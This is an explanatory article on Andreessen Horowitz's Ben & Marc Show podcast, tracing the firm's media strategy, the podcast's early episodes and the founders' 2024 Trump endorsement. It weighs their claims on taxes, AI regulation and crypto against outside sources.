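# The Ben &amp; Marc Show: how Andreessen Horowitz's founders built a podcast into the firm's media strategy

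## How a16z came to publish for itself, 2009 to 2022

*The Ben & Marc Show* is the podcast of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They discuss technology, business, politics and policy, sometimes with guests. The show's feed carried 31 episodes between October 2023 and January 2026. The firm is known as a16z, after the sixteen letters between the "a" of Andreessen and the "z" of Horowitz. It also runs an older and busier podcast, the a16z Show (formerly the a16z Podcast). The firm had been publishing for itself for most of a decade when the founders got their own feed.

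### The founders and the value of a name

Andreessen co-founded Netscape in 1994, when he was twenty-two, and its web browser set off the internet boom. Horowitz worked there as a product manager. Friend's New Yorker profile *Tomorrow's Advance Man* (2015) recounts one of their first quarrels, in 1996, when Horowitz accused Andreessen of giving the company's new strategy to a reporter too soon. Andreessen swore at him and told him to do the next interview himself. They kept working together and founded Loudcloud, later Opsware, which Horowitz ran and sold to Hewlett-Packard in 2007. In July 2009 they opened a16z with a fund of $300 million. Horowitz did most of the managing and Andreessen most of the talking. "He was Beyoncé, and I was Kelly Rowland," Horowitz joked in Fortune's *Silicon Valley's stealth power* (2014).

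A venture capital firm raises money from pension funds, university endowments and similar investors, buys stakes in young companies, and keeps a share of any profit. Most of these investments do poorly. In 2015, by Friend's count, about 3,000 startups a year reached a16z through an introduction. The firm invested in fifteen, of which at least ten would fold and perhaps one would become enormous. The firm's returns depend on investing in that one company, whose founders can usually choose among several investors whose money is equally good.

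In *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?*, Hsu (2004) estimated the price of that choice. He studied startups that received more than one offer in their first professional round of funding, which let him compare different investors' offers to the same company. Founders were three times more likely to accept an offer from a high-reputation investor, and such investors got their shares at a discount of 10 to 14 percent. Hsu explained in Knowledge at Wharton's article on the paper that a borrower has no reason to care which bank lends the money if the terms are similar, but a startup also wants the investor's standing and its contacts among customers, suppliers and bankers. Friend puts the discount at 25 percent but cites no source.

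A venture firm's reputation normally rests on past returns, and a16z had none to show in 2009, so publicity was a quicker way to build one. Its founders were already well known, even though the firm was not. Andreessen had been on the cover of Time by the age of twenty-four, and he and Horowitz had put their own money into dozens of startups. The notes to a November 2025 episode of their show nonetheless describe "two unknown entrepreneurs" with "zero investing track record", which makes the firm's start sound humbler than it was.

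### Courting the press

Margit Wennmachers, co-founder of the public relations agency OutCast, had the job of getting a16z that name. She represented the firm at its launch and joined it as a partner in 2010. Most venture firms then thought that no press was good press, according to *How to Win Founders and Influence Everybody*, Hempel's (2018) Wired profile of Wennmachers. Wennmachers got Andreessen onto Charlie Rose's TV talk show to announce the new firm, and she wanted a magazine cover. In Wennmachers and Chokshi's podcast episode *Brand Building Ideas… and People* (2019), she explained that a printed cover people saw at the airport still made a statement, even with everyone reading news on Twitter.

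According to the November 2025 episode notes, the Fortune cover caused a "cartel meltdown" among rival firms. This is the founders' own account, from their own show, but it has some outside support. In The New Yorker in June 2021, Anna Wiener cited a 2012 New York Times article in which venture capitalists named the rise of a16z as the main reason their industry had begun to seek attention. By then, other firms were hiring their own communications staff.

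The best-known product of these years was the essay "Why Software Is Eating the World", published under Andreessen's name in the Wall Street Journal in 2011 after what the episode notes call a casual lunch conversation. Andreessen argued that software companies were about to take over large parts of the economy, including industries where companies had never thought of themselves as technical. Wiener reads the essay as both a forecast and an investment thesis, and she points out its use for "deal flow", the supply of startups that come to an investor looking for money. Founders who found the essay convincing had a good reason to approach Andreessen first.

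The essay and the covers came out of a lot of patient work on reporters. When Microsoft bought the calling service Skype in 2011, a16z held only a small stake, worth $50 million at purchase. Wennmachers had Andreessen in the office by five in the morning, before the markets opened, while a colleague phoned a list of journalists and offered each of them ten minutes with him. Hempel presents this as setting the narrative before anyone else could. Wennmachers also hosted off-the-record dinners at her house, where reporters met startup founders. The journalist Eric Newcomer went to one in 2014 and felt he had finally been let inside Silicon Valley.

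Newcomer's *The Unauthorized Story of Andreessen Horowitz* (2021) is the fullest and least friendly account of this system. An executive at a rival agency told him that Wennmachers cut off information to people who crossed the firm. Many of his sources are anonymous. Wennmachers spoke to him for over an hour on condition that he not quote her, and asked him to write that she strenuously disputed many of his facts and characterisations.

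### Going direct

In 2014 a16z hired Sonal Chokshi, an editor at Wired, to run its publishing, and the a16z Podcast began that year. The episode with Wennmachers in November 2019 was the podcast's 499th. Newcomer reported that about a tenth of the firm's 200 employees worked in marketing by January 2021. Benedict Evans, formerly the firm's in-house analyst, liked to describe a16z as a media company that made its money through venture capital.

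Silicon Valley calls this "going direct," which means publishing to an audience through one's own channels instead of through journalists. People who do it often have a grievance against the press, but a16z had its editor and its podcast before it had much of one. As late as May 2015, the New Yorker ran Friend's long and mostly admiring profile. Wennmachers felt the firm had talked about itself enough, but she agreed to the profile because she did not want the magazine's one big article on venture capital to be about somebody else.

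Relations soured soon afterwards. Newcomer dates the change to 2015, when the Wall Street Journal exposed the blood-testing company Theranos. The exposé embarrassed technology reporters who had missed the story and made their editors want tougher coverage. Newcomer mentions no a16z investment in Theranos, but Andreessen began blocking the company's critics on Twitter. Zenefits, a human resources software company that a16z had backed heavily and promoted to the press, then ran into trouble. In September 2016 the Journal reported that a16z's returns trailed those of rivals such as Benchmark and Sequoia. The firm responded with a long blog post about how investors value their holdings, and a few weeks later Andreessen deleted his old tweets and largely left Twitter.

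By early 2021, Newcomer wrote, a16z had "largely stopped cooperating with the media", even anonymously, and reporters at several top outlets had told him the same. He could not tell how much of this was tactical and how much was real dislike. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company with Andreessen on its board, had gone further in November 2020, publishing a blog post to warn that the New York Times was about to run a negative story about it. Coinbase got its version out first, but the Times story, on the company's treatment of Black employees, still drew on accounts from 23 current and former staff.

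### "One on One with A and Z"

The direct forerunner of *The Ben & Marc Show* started in 2021 on Clubhouse, a live audio app in which a16z had invested. Andreessen and Horowitz called it "One on One with A and Z" and used it to answer questions people had sent them on Twitter. According to a16z, the idea came partly from a 1980s newspaper column in which Andy Grove of the chipmaker Intel answered readers' questions. The firm released the first two sessions on a new feed called a16z Live, then again as a single, almost three-hour episode of the a16z Podcast.

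The show was one of about a dozen the firm had on Clubhouse, where Andreessen had five million followers. The format suited people who had stopped giving interviews. The public supplied the subjects, and the hosts could choose which questions to answer and for how long, with no reporter to ask follow-up questions. Reporters had trouble even listening in because investors on Clubhouse, including Andreessen, often blocked them, as Vice noted in *A16z Launched Its 'Future' Blog by Arguing Financial Speculation Is Good* (2021). The founders returned to this format in October 2023, when they answered listeners' questions from X, formerly Twitter, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023).

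### Future, the magazine

The firm's larger media project in 2021 was a written magazine. In January Wennmachers announced "a new and separate media property" whose lens would be "rational optimism about technology and the future". Writing as someone who had grown up on a pig farm, she said it was better to be alive after the industrial revolution than before it. The magazine, Future, opened on June 15 with more than thirty pieces and the promise of a new "drop" every month. Chokshi was editor-in-chief. Maggie Leung, a former CNN editor, was executive editor, and seven people worked on the project at launch, according to TheWrap's *VC Firm Andreessen Horowitz Launches 'Optimistic' Tech News Website* (2021).

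Future's contributors were mostly investors, executives and founders writing about their own fields. The guidelines called for "could" and ruled out "should", and the reporter Dan Primack, cited by Boing Boing (2021), summed up the policy as no political commentary, no investigations and no negativity. The founders' podcast would not follow the rule on politics. Wennmachers was open about the commercial purpose. At the launch, she said the firm wanted to write about "stuff we know and that we invest in". She also told the news site Protocol that a16z was in the business of "providing returns for LPs", the limited partners whose money it invests. The blog post *Andreessen Horowitz's 'Future' is a media machine* quotes this remark and responds by comparing Future to an inflight magazine.

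Journalists had been arguing about the project since January. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, tweeted that the industry needed more independent views and less sycophancy. Roberts and Morris (2021), in *Tech and crypto funder Andreessen Horowitz wants to replace the media*, a Fortune newsletter, were more torn. They found the firm's existing newsletters on financial technology excellent, and better than much of what passed for journalism, but disliked the prospect of a16z gaining more influence than the Times or the Journal without taking on a newspaper's duty to challenge the powerful. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, thought the fear exaggerated, since the a16z Podcast had been running since 2014 without drowning out other voices. He granted that nobody could expect a venture firm to be truly critical of its own investments, but argued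 that the New York Times also had a point of view, and that its scepticism fitted what its subscribers paid for.

The alarm eased once the magazine was published. Mathew Ingram gave his verdict in the headline of his piece for the Columbia Journalism Review, *Andreessen Horowitz's new media entity is an op-ed page* (2021). He meant it partly as reassurance, since Chokshi had told him that Future would not attempt reporting and that others already did it well. Vice was harsher and saw an attempt to revive the obsequious technology writing of an earlier period. Wiener made the most concrete complaint, that many of the contributors had received a16z money and Future did not disclose this beside their articles. This seems to me equivalent to an undeclared interest on any op-ed page, and the editors could have fixed it with one line per article.

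Newcomer, whose January article had helped start the row, now called the backlash overblown. He wrote in *Andreessen Horowitz and the 'Future' of Media* (2021) that Future was "a bunch of essays" and that anyone who read nothing else would miss most of what was happening in technology. He agreed with Wiener about disclosure, but his main objection was that the firm's leaders published without talking to reporters. Reporters who cannot talk to a company's leaders get more things wrong and end up relying on whichever employees are angry enough to break a confidentiality agreement. He wrote that Future made it easier for Andreessen to put out his message without facing questions. This is the better criticism, and it applies at least as much to a podcast hosted by the founders.

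Future barely began to compete with the press. Ed Zitron had warned in *The Future of Nothing*, in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, that it published too little to keep readers coming back. The traffic-measurement company Similarweb estimated that Future's website had about 1.3 million visits in July 2022 and 423,000 in September. Roush (2022), in *Andreessen Horowitz shuts tech pub Future*, relayed those estimates from the news site Insider. The last article, an interview on machine learning and biology, went up on October 5. Leung and the managing editor, Amelia Salyers, left, as did the crypto editor after six months and the biology editor after seven. By the start of December, Insider was reporting that the magazine was closing.

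Pixel Envy's *Andreessen Horowitz Stops Producing Marketing Gunge at Future.com* (2022) reproduces remarks made to Insider by a person familiar with the firm's plans. This person said that a16z remained committed to "going direct" and would publish on its main website from then on, having concluded that a separate brand was not worth the time and energy when the firm itself was so prominent. An insider would be inclined to present the decision favorably, and the fall in traffic is a simpler explanation, but the stated reason has some merit. Future had needed editors, outside contributors and a name that readers had to learn, whereas people already knew Andreessen and Horowitz. *Copycats can drown* (2022), an issue of TechCrunch's Startups Weekly newsletter, reported that the firm was working on a new podcast about technology and culture as the magazine shut.

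## The launch and the audience-question episodes, 2023 to June 2024

Andreessen and Horowitz's first conversation was about Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer*, which opened in July 2023. The firm posted it on August 2 as *Oppenheimer & the Catastrophe of Communism* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023). They discussed the film's accuracy, and also communism, because J. Robert Oppenheimer's ties to party members had ended his political career. According to the show's page on a16z's site, *The Ben & Marc Show Podcast*, a second conversation, about AI and the film industry, followed on October 1 and a third on October 21.

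*The Ben & Marc Show* didn't get its own audio feed until October 23. Andreessen and Horowitz released the Oppenheimer conversation there that day and the other two the next day. On October 25 the firm's main podcast also ran the third conversation, with links for subscribing to the new feed.

No launch announcement has turned up, so the dates are the best evidence of why the founders started the show. Andreessen had returned to writing long essays, publishing "Why AI Will Save the World" in June and "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in mid-October, a week before the feed opened. The third conversation was about the manifesto. The manifesto probably explains the timing of the feed, since the founders had a controversy to answer and two older recordings to release alongside their response. It cannot explain why they started the show, which was already more than ten weeks old. The name was not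 yet settled either, and Horowitz opened the manifesto episode by welcoming listeners to the Marc and Ben podcast.

### The format

The two founders usually talked alone, without a moderator. Between October 2023 and June 2024 they released sixteen episodes on the feed, totaling about twenty-four hours. The videos went up on a16z's YouTube channel at first, but by June 2024 the show had its own channel. The hosts split large subjects into series, with three episodes on universities, two on startups and two on AI companies. They collected audience questions on X, as they had for their Clubhouse show.

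| Date on the feed | Subject | Length | Listeners' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 23, 2023 | *Oppenheimer* and communism | 1 h 53 min | Yes |
| Oct 24, 2023 | AI in Hollywood | 2 h 16 min | Yes |
| Oct 24, 2023 | The Techno-Optimist Manifesto | 1 h 21 min | Yes |
| Dec 5, 2023 | Open question session | 1 h 21 min | Yes |
| Dec 20, 2023 | Longevity, with Tony Robbins | 1 h 26 min | No |
| Jan 13, 2024 | Universities: problems | 1 h 46 min | No |
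| Jan 23, 2024 | Universities: proposals | 1 h 54 min | No |
| Feb 1, 2024 | Universities: questions | 1 h 28 min | Yes |
| Feb 28, 2024 | Crypto, with Chris Dixon | 1 h 32 min | Some |
| Apr 3, 2024 | Politics and technology | 1 h 46 min | Some |
| Apr 24, 2024 | Startups after the pandemic, part 1 | 1 h 14 min | Yes |
| May 1, 2024 | Startups after the pandemic, part 2 | 1 h 16 min | Yes |
| May 9, 2024 | AI companies, part 1 | 1 h 15 min | Yes |
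| May 16, 2024 | AI companies, part 2 | 1 h 15 min | Yes |
| May 20, 2024 | The American Dream | 59 min | No |
| Jun 28, 2024 | The history of Netscape | 1 h 45 min | No |

The last column is based on the publisher's notes, as reproduced in My Podcast Data's *Explorez tous les épisodes de The Ben & Marc Show*. Eleven of the sixteen episodes used listeners' questions. The notes for the eight later episodes that year mention no questions, so the practice seems to have stopped after May 16, 2024.

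### Defending the manifesto

In his manifesto, Andreessen presents technology and free markets as the main sources of human progress. Horowitz had read the drafts, and before taking any questions he brought up his favorite attack on it, a TechCrunch article asking when Andreessen had last talked to a poor person. Horowitz replied that Andreessen had grown up without money in a tiny Wisconsin town and gone to bad public schools, while the article's writers had gone to Ivy League universities. Andreessen called the article an example of a "luxury belief", the writer Rob Henderson's term for an opinion held by people too comfortable to suffer its consequences. In these replies, neither man said when Andreessen had last talked to a poor person. Andreessen then addressed the substance, arguing that markets had been lifting people out of poverty for 500 years and that life in China improved whenever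 the Communist Party gave markets more room.

Horowitz and Andreessen then answered fourteen questions, none of them hostile. The writer Shaka Senghor, whom Horowitz introduced as a friend of both hosts, asked how to spread "transformative philosophies like yours" in communities where despair was common. Horowitz talked about self-determination and Marcus Garvey. Andreessen added that technology helps the poor most because it lowers prices, and that more people now had smartphones and internet access than had electricity or running water at home. He was wrong about electricity. By 2023 about nine in ten people had it, while roughly two in three were online.

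Another listener asked what "effective pessimism" would look like. Andreessen conceded that people have used nearly every technology for harm as well as good, beginning with fire. He thought people could either support technology and fix problems as they came up, or start from the dangers, which in his experience led to ever more extreme positions. As an example, he called the effective ban on new civilian nuclear reactors in the 1970s and 1980s the biggest policy mistake of his lifetime, and said that without it Russia would not have had the oil money for its war in Ukraine. The argument for nuclear power as a source of clean electricity is strong, but the claim about Russia needs a further step, because most oil goes into vehicles rather than power stations.

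A few questions contained real objections. One listener wrote that, apart from Bell Labs, which AT&T's monopoly had funded, he had yet to see private investment produce systemic progress. Andreessen called the National Science Foundation's spending an outstanding investment for society and agreed that private companies might never have done much of that research. He then listed corporate laboratories that had done important work, including Google's, which produced the recent breakthrough in AI. He said the Manhattan and Apollo projects came from a time when the country was more militarized, and he did not know whether he wanted to return to that.

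Horowitz was less forthcoming when a listener asked exactly how markets would prevent monopolies. He said that large companies adapt more slowly as they age, and that Google had invented most of the new AI technology and then let OpenAI get ahead. He argued that new AI companies and open-source AI would break such monopolies if they were free to compete, and that crypto could do the same to the big banks. He and Andreessen said the obstacle was what economists call "Baptists and bootleggers", an alliance in which reformers demand a rule for moral reasons and incumbents support it because it keeps out competitors. Such alliances do form, but Horowitz was recommending technologies that his firm invests in. His answer did not mention a16z's crypto funds, which the notes to a later episode put at more than $7 billion.

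Luke Croft asked whether people who hated their jobs should be allowed not to work if technology made goods abundant. Andreessen imagined that some people would write poetry and make music, as Marx had hoped, while others would live like farm animals, which he called the "Cheetos and meth" scenario. Horowitz said the United States had already tried a universal basic income on Native American reservations, at about $65,000 a year per resident, and that it had worked badly. No such general payment exists. Some tribes share casino profits with their members, but the amounts vary widely, and many tribes have no such profits to share.

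The most revealing answer came near the end, to a question about whether anyone can control a technology after its release. Andreessen aimed his reply at the AI researchers then warning of catastrophe. He argued that inventors are poor judges of what their inventions will do. His example was Thomas Edison, who he said was sure that people would use the phonograph to hear sermons at home. Edison's own list of uses, from 1878, starts with dictation and includes music, so the story is shaky, though Edison did misjudge which use would matter most. Andreessen also returned to a scene from *Oppenheimer* in which President Truman throws the physicist out of his office, and said that an elected president was the right person to decide about the bomb. He said technologists should be wary of social engineering in their spare time, and admitted that "we" were not. This is a good argument, but it counts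 equally against Andreessen's own manifesto on how to order society, since he is a technologist himself, the co-inventor of a web browser.

The hosts praised only one criticism of the manifesto's ideas, which had come from someone on X. Andreessen had borrowed the economist David Friedman's claim that people do things for others out of love, for money or under force, and that love "doesn't scale" beyond families and friends. The critic pointed out that many inventors and artists work out of love. Horowitz agreed, but said that love is no longer enough once the inventor has to hire people. Andreessen complained that most of the other attacks had been on him personally and said he would love to see more substantive responses, but the hosts had not invited a critic onto the show.

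The firm reran the episode on its main podcast on January 1, 2026, under the label "Perennial". The rerun is fourteen minutes shorter but still covers every topic in the original chapter list. The new show notes describe Horowitz and Andreessen less enthusiastically, and they omit the hope in the October 2023 notes that listeners would "join us in this Techno-Optimist movement".

### Five hours on universities

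One of the manifesto questions compared Chinese and Western education. Andreessen called American colleges a cartel because they depend on federal student loans and run the accreditation agencies that decide which colleges qualify for those loans. He said "we could spend hours on that," and in January 2024, when Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania were both looking for new presidents, he and Horowitz spent more than five hours on the subject.

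In the first episode of this series, Andreessen divided the university into twelve functions. He said it issues credentials, teaches courses, does research, advises on policy, gives moral instruction, pursues social reform and brings in immigrants. It also acts as a sports league, a hedge fund (the endowment), an adult day care center, a dating site and a lobbying firm. Horowitz said that society was "running a scam and ripping off a huge percentage of our young people", who pay for college expecting a better job and do not get one.

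Specialists considered the series more carefully than the press had considered the manifesto. Horn, in *In Conversation on College*, discussed it over two podcast episodes with Diane Tavenner, who had run charter schools, and Stacey Childress, an education adviser at McKinsey. All three disclosed that they are trustees of Minerva University, a young competitor to traditional colleges. They liked the list of functions and would not have removed anything from it. Childress wanted to add the university's role as a major regional employer, and Horn wanted to add the social network that students join.

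Their main complaint was that the hosts generalized from a small group of institutions. Horn said that only 59 of about 4,000 American colleges admit fewer than a quarter of their applicants, although he thought the hosts had in mind the wider group of residential universities. He also pointed out that a degree still pays off on average. "Scam" comes closest to the truth for the roughly 38 percent of students who have not graduated after six years, many of whom have debts. He said tuition after discounts had been fairly flat for fifteen years, while universities' own spending had kept rising. These corrections are serious because the problems of students who drop out and the problems at Harvard would need very different remedies.

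In the second episode, on remedies, the hosts went back through a university's functions and asked which of them a startup could take over, according to the chapter lists reproduced in New Savanna's blog post *Crisis in Higher Education & Possible Solutions + Q&A* (2024). They also wanted existing universities to cut administrators and grade on a curve again. The curve was meant to restore the value of a degree, according to Glasp's machine-generated summary, *Fixing Higher Education & New Startup Opportunities*.

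In the second part of Horn's discussion, Tavenner called grading on a curve "the dumbest idea I've heard in a really long time" and added that the hosts had explained its drawbacks themselves. She preferred tests that certify what a student can do. She also criticized the suggestion, made partly as a joke, that $70,000 a year in tuition would pay for a full-time private tutor, because the country cannot find enough ordinary teachers. Horn thought it naive to halve the administration while universities kept all their functions. But he agreed with Horowitz that an independent body should certify competence, and with both hosts that accreditation keeps new universities out. He said Minerva had cost about $100 million to launch.

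Listeners' questions came only in the third episode, after more than three and a half hours of the hosts' analysis. Listeners asked how to choose a university president, why a degree takes four years and what trustees are for. One asked whether, at eighteen, the hosts would choose Harvard, a private tutor or a Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to skip or leave college. Most of the questioners accepted the hosts' view that the system was failing and asked for advice about it. The closest to a challenge came from a listener who had heard from the chancellor of a large university that grants to poorer students were driving up tuition. The listener asked whether, if that was correct, other models of financial aid could offset the increase.

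### The other episodes

According to the notes for The Ben & Marc Show's *What is the Future of Hollywood?*, the episode combined two recordings, the first made before the screenwriters' union settled its strike with the studios. In the video version, a16z's *AI and the Future of Hollywood* (2023), the founders expected AI to produce generic mob movies but no new *Godfather*. They thought some film crew jobs would disappear, while cheaper tools would let more people make films outside the studios.

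The open session in December 2023 covered fourteen questions in eighty minutes. The first, about the best way to approach a venture capitalist, took just over four minutes. Other listeners asked whether the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX would bring more regulation, and whether AI could replace governments.

Both guests in this period had books to promote. Tony Robbins, the motivational speaker, joined the hosts and a16z's Vijay Pande to discuss gene editing and regenerative medicine. The episode notes advertise reasons why this "might be the best time to be alive" and link to Robbins's next event and preorders for his next book. Chris Dixon, who runs a16z's crypto funds, discussed *Read Write Own*, his book on blockchains, and whether the technology could inspire a new political ideology.

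The April and May 2024 episodes were closer to the hosts' own work. Horowitz told startup founders that "the spreadsheet is not actually the business", whatever they had learned in business school. On AI, listeners asked how a small company could compete with the computing power and data of the largest ones. The hosts answered that data is overrated as something to sell, and in an excerpt on Podchaser one of them says that no large marketplace for it exists. The lack of a market is weak evidence about whether data gives Google or Meta an advantage, since a company with valuable data has good reason to keep it. The firm reran the AI episode on its main podcast in June.

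The American Dream episode, on May 20, returned to the manifesto's argument about prices. Its notes link to the economist Mark Perry's "Chart of the Century", which shows the prices of hospital care and college tuition rising much faster than inflation while televisions get cheaper.

*Marc Andreessen on Building Netscape & the Birth of the Browser* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), released in June, covered Andreessen's childhood, his work on the Mosaic browser as a student at the University of Illinois and the legal fights that followed. Horowitz said at the start that nobody had told the story fully or accurately. He had worked at Netscape, so he knew more than most interviewers would, but he had also been Andreessen's business partner for a quarter of a century.

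## Policy and the presidential election, April to November 2024

Government had come up as an obstacle to technology in many early episodes, and in April 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz devoted an episode to it, *Politics & the Future of Tech with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. In their notes, they promised to explain why the political interests of "Big Tech" conflict with "a positive technological future" and why AI needs to be decentralized so that a few companies do not control it.

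Horowitz had already set out the firm's political position in a late 2023 blog post, which SiliconANGLE (2024) quotes. He described a16z as "non-partisan, one-issue voters" who would back any candidate with an optimistic view of technology and oppose any who wanted to "choke off important technologies". On July 5, 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) gave this position a name in *The Little Tech Agenda*. They used "Little Tech" to mean startups, and argued that bad government policy was now the biggest threat to them. In their view, a startup can start from scratch but is otherwise at a disadvantage, because its established competitors have the brand, the customers and the money, and can also use their political influence to get rules that newcomers cannot meet. Economists call this use of influence regulatory capture, and the founders had already complained about it in the manifesto episode.

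They cited as evidence of the damage that American productivity now grows more slowly than it did before the 1970s. The slowdown is real, but economists have proposed many causes for it, and the figure alone cannot show that regulatory capture is the main one. They also wrote in the essay that the firm would support politicians who supported Little Tech and oppose those who opposed it, regardless of their party or other views.

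### The endorsement

Eleven days later, in the episode of July 16, 2024, the founders applied this rule to the presidential election, and both said they were supporting Donald Trump. Horowitz, who expected his mother to be angry, said, "Sorry, Mom." The episode is titled *The Little Tech Agenda: Biden vs. Trump* on the podcast feed, where it runs for an hour and 25 minutes, and *Trump Vs. Biden: Tech Policy* on a16z's website.

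Andreessen and Horowitz recorded the episode just after a gunman had tried to kill Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania. Andreessen said the two had eaten dinner with Trump at his New Jersey golf club ten days earlier, in a passage transcribed in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (Masnick, 2026), an article on the technology blog Techdirt. Horowitz was friendly with Trump's daughter Ivanka, who had recently brought her children to his house. The founders had met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, but their attempts to see Biden himself had failed.

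Andreessen and Horowitz had three concerns: a proposed tax, the regulation of AI and the government's treatment of crypto. Andreessen conceded that most voters would regard these as "subsidiary".

### The tax on unrealized gains

The Biden administration's proposed tax on unrealized gains, the rise in value of assets that the owner has not sold, was "the final straw" for Andreessen. Under existing law, shareholders pay tax on a share's rise in value only after selling it. The proposal would have required people worth more than $100 million to pay at least 25 percent of their income in tax each year, counting unrealized gains as income.

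Hetzner's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, the fullest news account of the episode, sets out Andreessen's objection to the tax. A founder's wealth is mostly shares in a private company, which are hard to sell, but the tax would be due in cash. Each time investors valued the company more highly, its founder would have to sell more shares to pay. Andreessen thought people would take well-paid jobs at Google instead of starting companies, and that venture capital would end. Horowitz said the United States would become Argentina.

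Suppose a founder's stake is worth $300 million at the latest funding round. She paid almost nothing for it and has little other wealth or income. Under the general rule in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *General Explanations of the Administration's Fiscal Year 2025 Revenue Proposals*, she would owe about $75 million and could pay it in nine yearly installments of $8.3 million. She could not pay those installments from a startup salary, so Andreessen was right up to this point.

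However, the proposal included an exception for people like her. Anyone whose tradeable assets made up less than 20 percent of their wealth counted as "illiquid" and could leave private shares out of the calculation. She would owe no minimum tax until she sold, when she would pay capital gains tax plus a deferral charge of at most 10 percent of the gain, or $30 million in her case. Neither Hetzner's account of the episode nor the most prominent attack on it mentions this exception, although it is the best answer to Andreessen's argument.

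Other provisions also softened the tax. It phased in between $100 million and $200 million of wealth, so someone worth $120 million would owe at most $10 million. Any payment was an advance on the tax due at sale, and the Treasury would refund part of it if the gains later disappeared. *Prepared Testimony for the Senate Budget Committee* (Yagan, 2023) said that owners of private businesses would not need to sell their stock to pay the previous year's version of the tax, which contained the same exception. Yagan was a former chief economist of the White House budget office, so he was not a neutral source, but the Treasury's text supports his claim.

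Founders still had reasons to dislike the plan. The same budget would have raised the top tax rate on long-term gains from 23.8 to 44.6 percent. With the maximum charge for delaying payment, the founder in the example would lose up to $164 million of her $300 million, compared with about $71 million under existing law. She would also lose the exception if her company went public or if she owned a lot of public stock. Rich investors with both public shares and startup stakes often would not qualify, and for them Andreessen's description was closer to the truth. In *Analysis of Harris's Billionaire Minimum Tax on Unrealized Capital Gains*, written for the Tax Foundation after Kamala Harris adopted the proposal, Watson and York said it would take the tax code "in the wrong direction".

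These are arguments against a heavy tax on very rich people, but they do not show that venture capital would end, since much of its money comes from pension funds and endowments and the tax would have applied to wealthy households. Horowitz said that the proposal "probably won't get all the way through the system", which makes it an odd deciding issue. Andreessen's other worry, that politicians would later lower the threshold and raise the rate, is harder to dismiss, because the federal income tax also began, in 1913, as a tax on a small minority.

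### AI and the classified mathematics

The founders criticized the executive order on AI that Biden had signed in October 2023. Andreessen said the government was about to create "an OPEC of AI", a cartel of a few large companies, and wondered whether the cause was ignorance or malevolence. Horowitz said such rules would "snuff out" Little Tech.

The order was much narrower than this. Lopatto quotes its threshold in *The moral bankruptcy of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, an attack on the episode published in The Verge a week later. A company had to report to the government if it trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It had to describe its plans, its security measures and the results of its safety tests, but it did not need permission to release the model. Arati Prabhakar,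 Biden's science and technology adviser, said that no existing model had crossed the general threshold. A training run of that size cost about $100 million, far more than an ordinary startup could afford.

A better version of the founders' argument is that computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold catches smaller companies every year, and that a rule Google can easily follow can take up much of a small company's time. Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, later made the second point on a Lawfare podcast, where he said startups lack the "sizable teams" they would need to comply with proposals that would make companies assess how people might misuse their products. This is a reasonable objection to burdensome rules, but Biden's order called for reports from a handful of companies.

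Andreessen said that he and Horowitz had told officials at a meeting that regulating AI as a technology, instead of regulating its uses, might mean banning kinds of mathematics. He said the officials replied, in words he called "verbatim", that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era and could "classify any area of math" that seemed to be leading somewhere bad. Andreessen said he could not tolerate the idea that linear algebra might become a state secret.

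He did not identify the official, and neither Hetzner nor Lopatto reports a reply from the White House. Someone may well have said something like it. The historical claim is exaggerated, because the government classified a great deal of weapons research while physicists went on publishing basic nuclear physics. The executive order contained nothing like the plan he described. Linear algebra is also a standard undergraduate subject, and it is hard to see how anyone could make it secret now.

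Andreessen added to his account of the meetings after the election. In December he said that officials had told him and Horowitz "flat out" not to fund AI startups. TechCrunch (2024) pointed out that nobody knew whom he had met or how the others remembered the meetings, and that the administration's public measures were milder than what he described. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, disputed his description, according to a later TechCrunch headline. When a clip of Andreessen's remarks resurfaced in March 2026, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, replied "True" on X, according to the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026). Sacks had not worked in Biden's White House, so his agreement is not evidence of what its officials said.

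### Crypto and the SEC

Horowitz called crypto "probably the most emotional topic". He and Andreessen accused the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, of going outside the law to crush the industry by suing companies one at a time. They complained that its chair, Gary Gensler, had ignored at least six requests for a meeting, even though a16z was the largest crypto investor in the world. Horowitz had even tried to reach him through his former office mate at MIT.

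The complaint about the SEC had some merit. A federal appeals court had ruled in August 2023 that the commission acted arbitrarily in refusing to approve a bitcoin fund. But Hetzner pointed out that the hosts never explained why regulators had become stricter. Crypto prices had crashed in 2022, and the exchange FTX had collapsed, exposing a huge fraud by its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Hetzner also blamed venture firms for setting off the run on Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. The bank run is less relevant to the SEC and crypto, but leaving out FTX was a serious omission, because customers had lost billions of dollars on the sort of business the hosts wanted regulators to leave alone.

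Lopatto added that Trump's own record was mixed. The SEC's long case against the crypto company Ripple began during his first term, and he had called bitcoin a scam as recently as 2021.

Fortune (2024) reported on the day of the episode that the firm had also given $44 million to Fairshake, a political fund that supports or opposes candidates of either party based on their position on crypto. Andreessen and Horowitz were among the ten biggest donors of the election cycle.

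### One-issue voters

Lopatto objected mainly on moral grounds, arguing that the founders had traded abortion rights, the rights of gay and trans people and possibly democracy itself for better treatment of crypto, AI and their own taxes. Horowitz's defense was that he was no expert on other areas of government and was judging the candidates on technology alone. CryptoSlate's *Andreessen Horowitz founders break rank to endorse Trump* quotes him as saying, "I wish we didn't have to pick a side." Lopatto did not accept this defense, and neither will readers who think a voter is responsible for a candidate's whole program.

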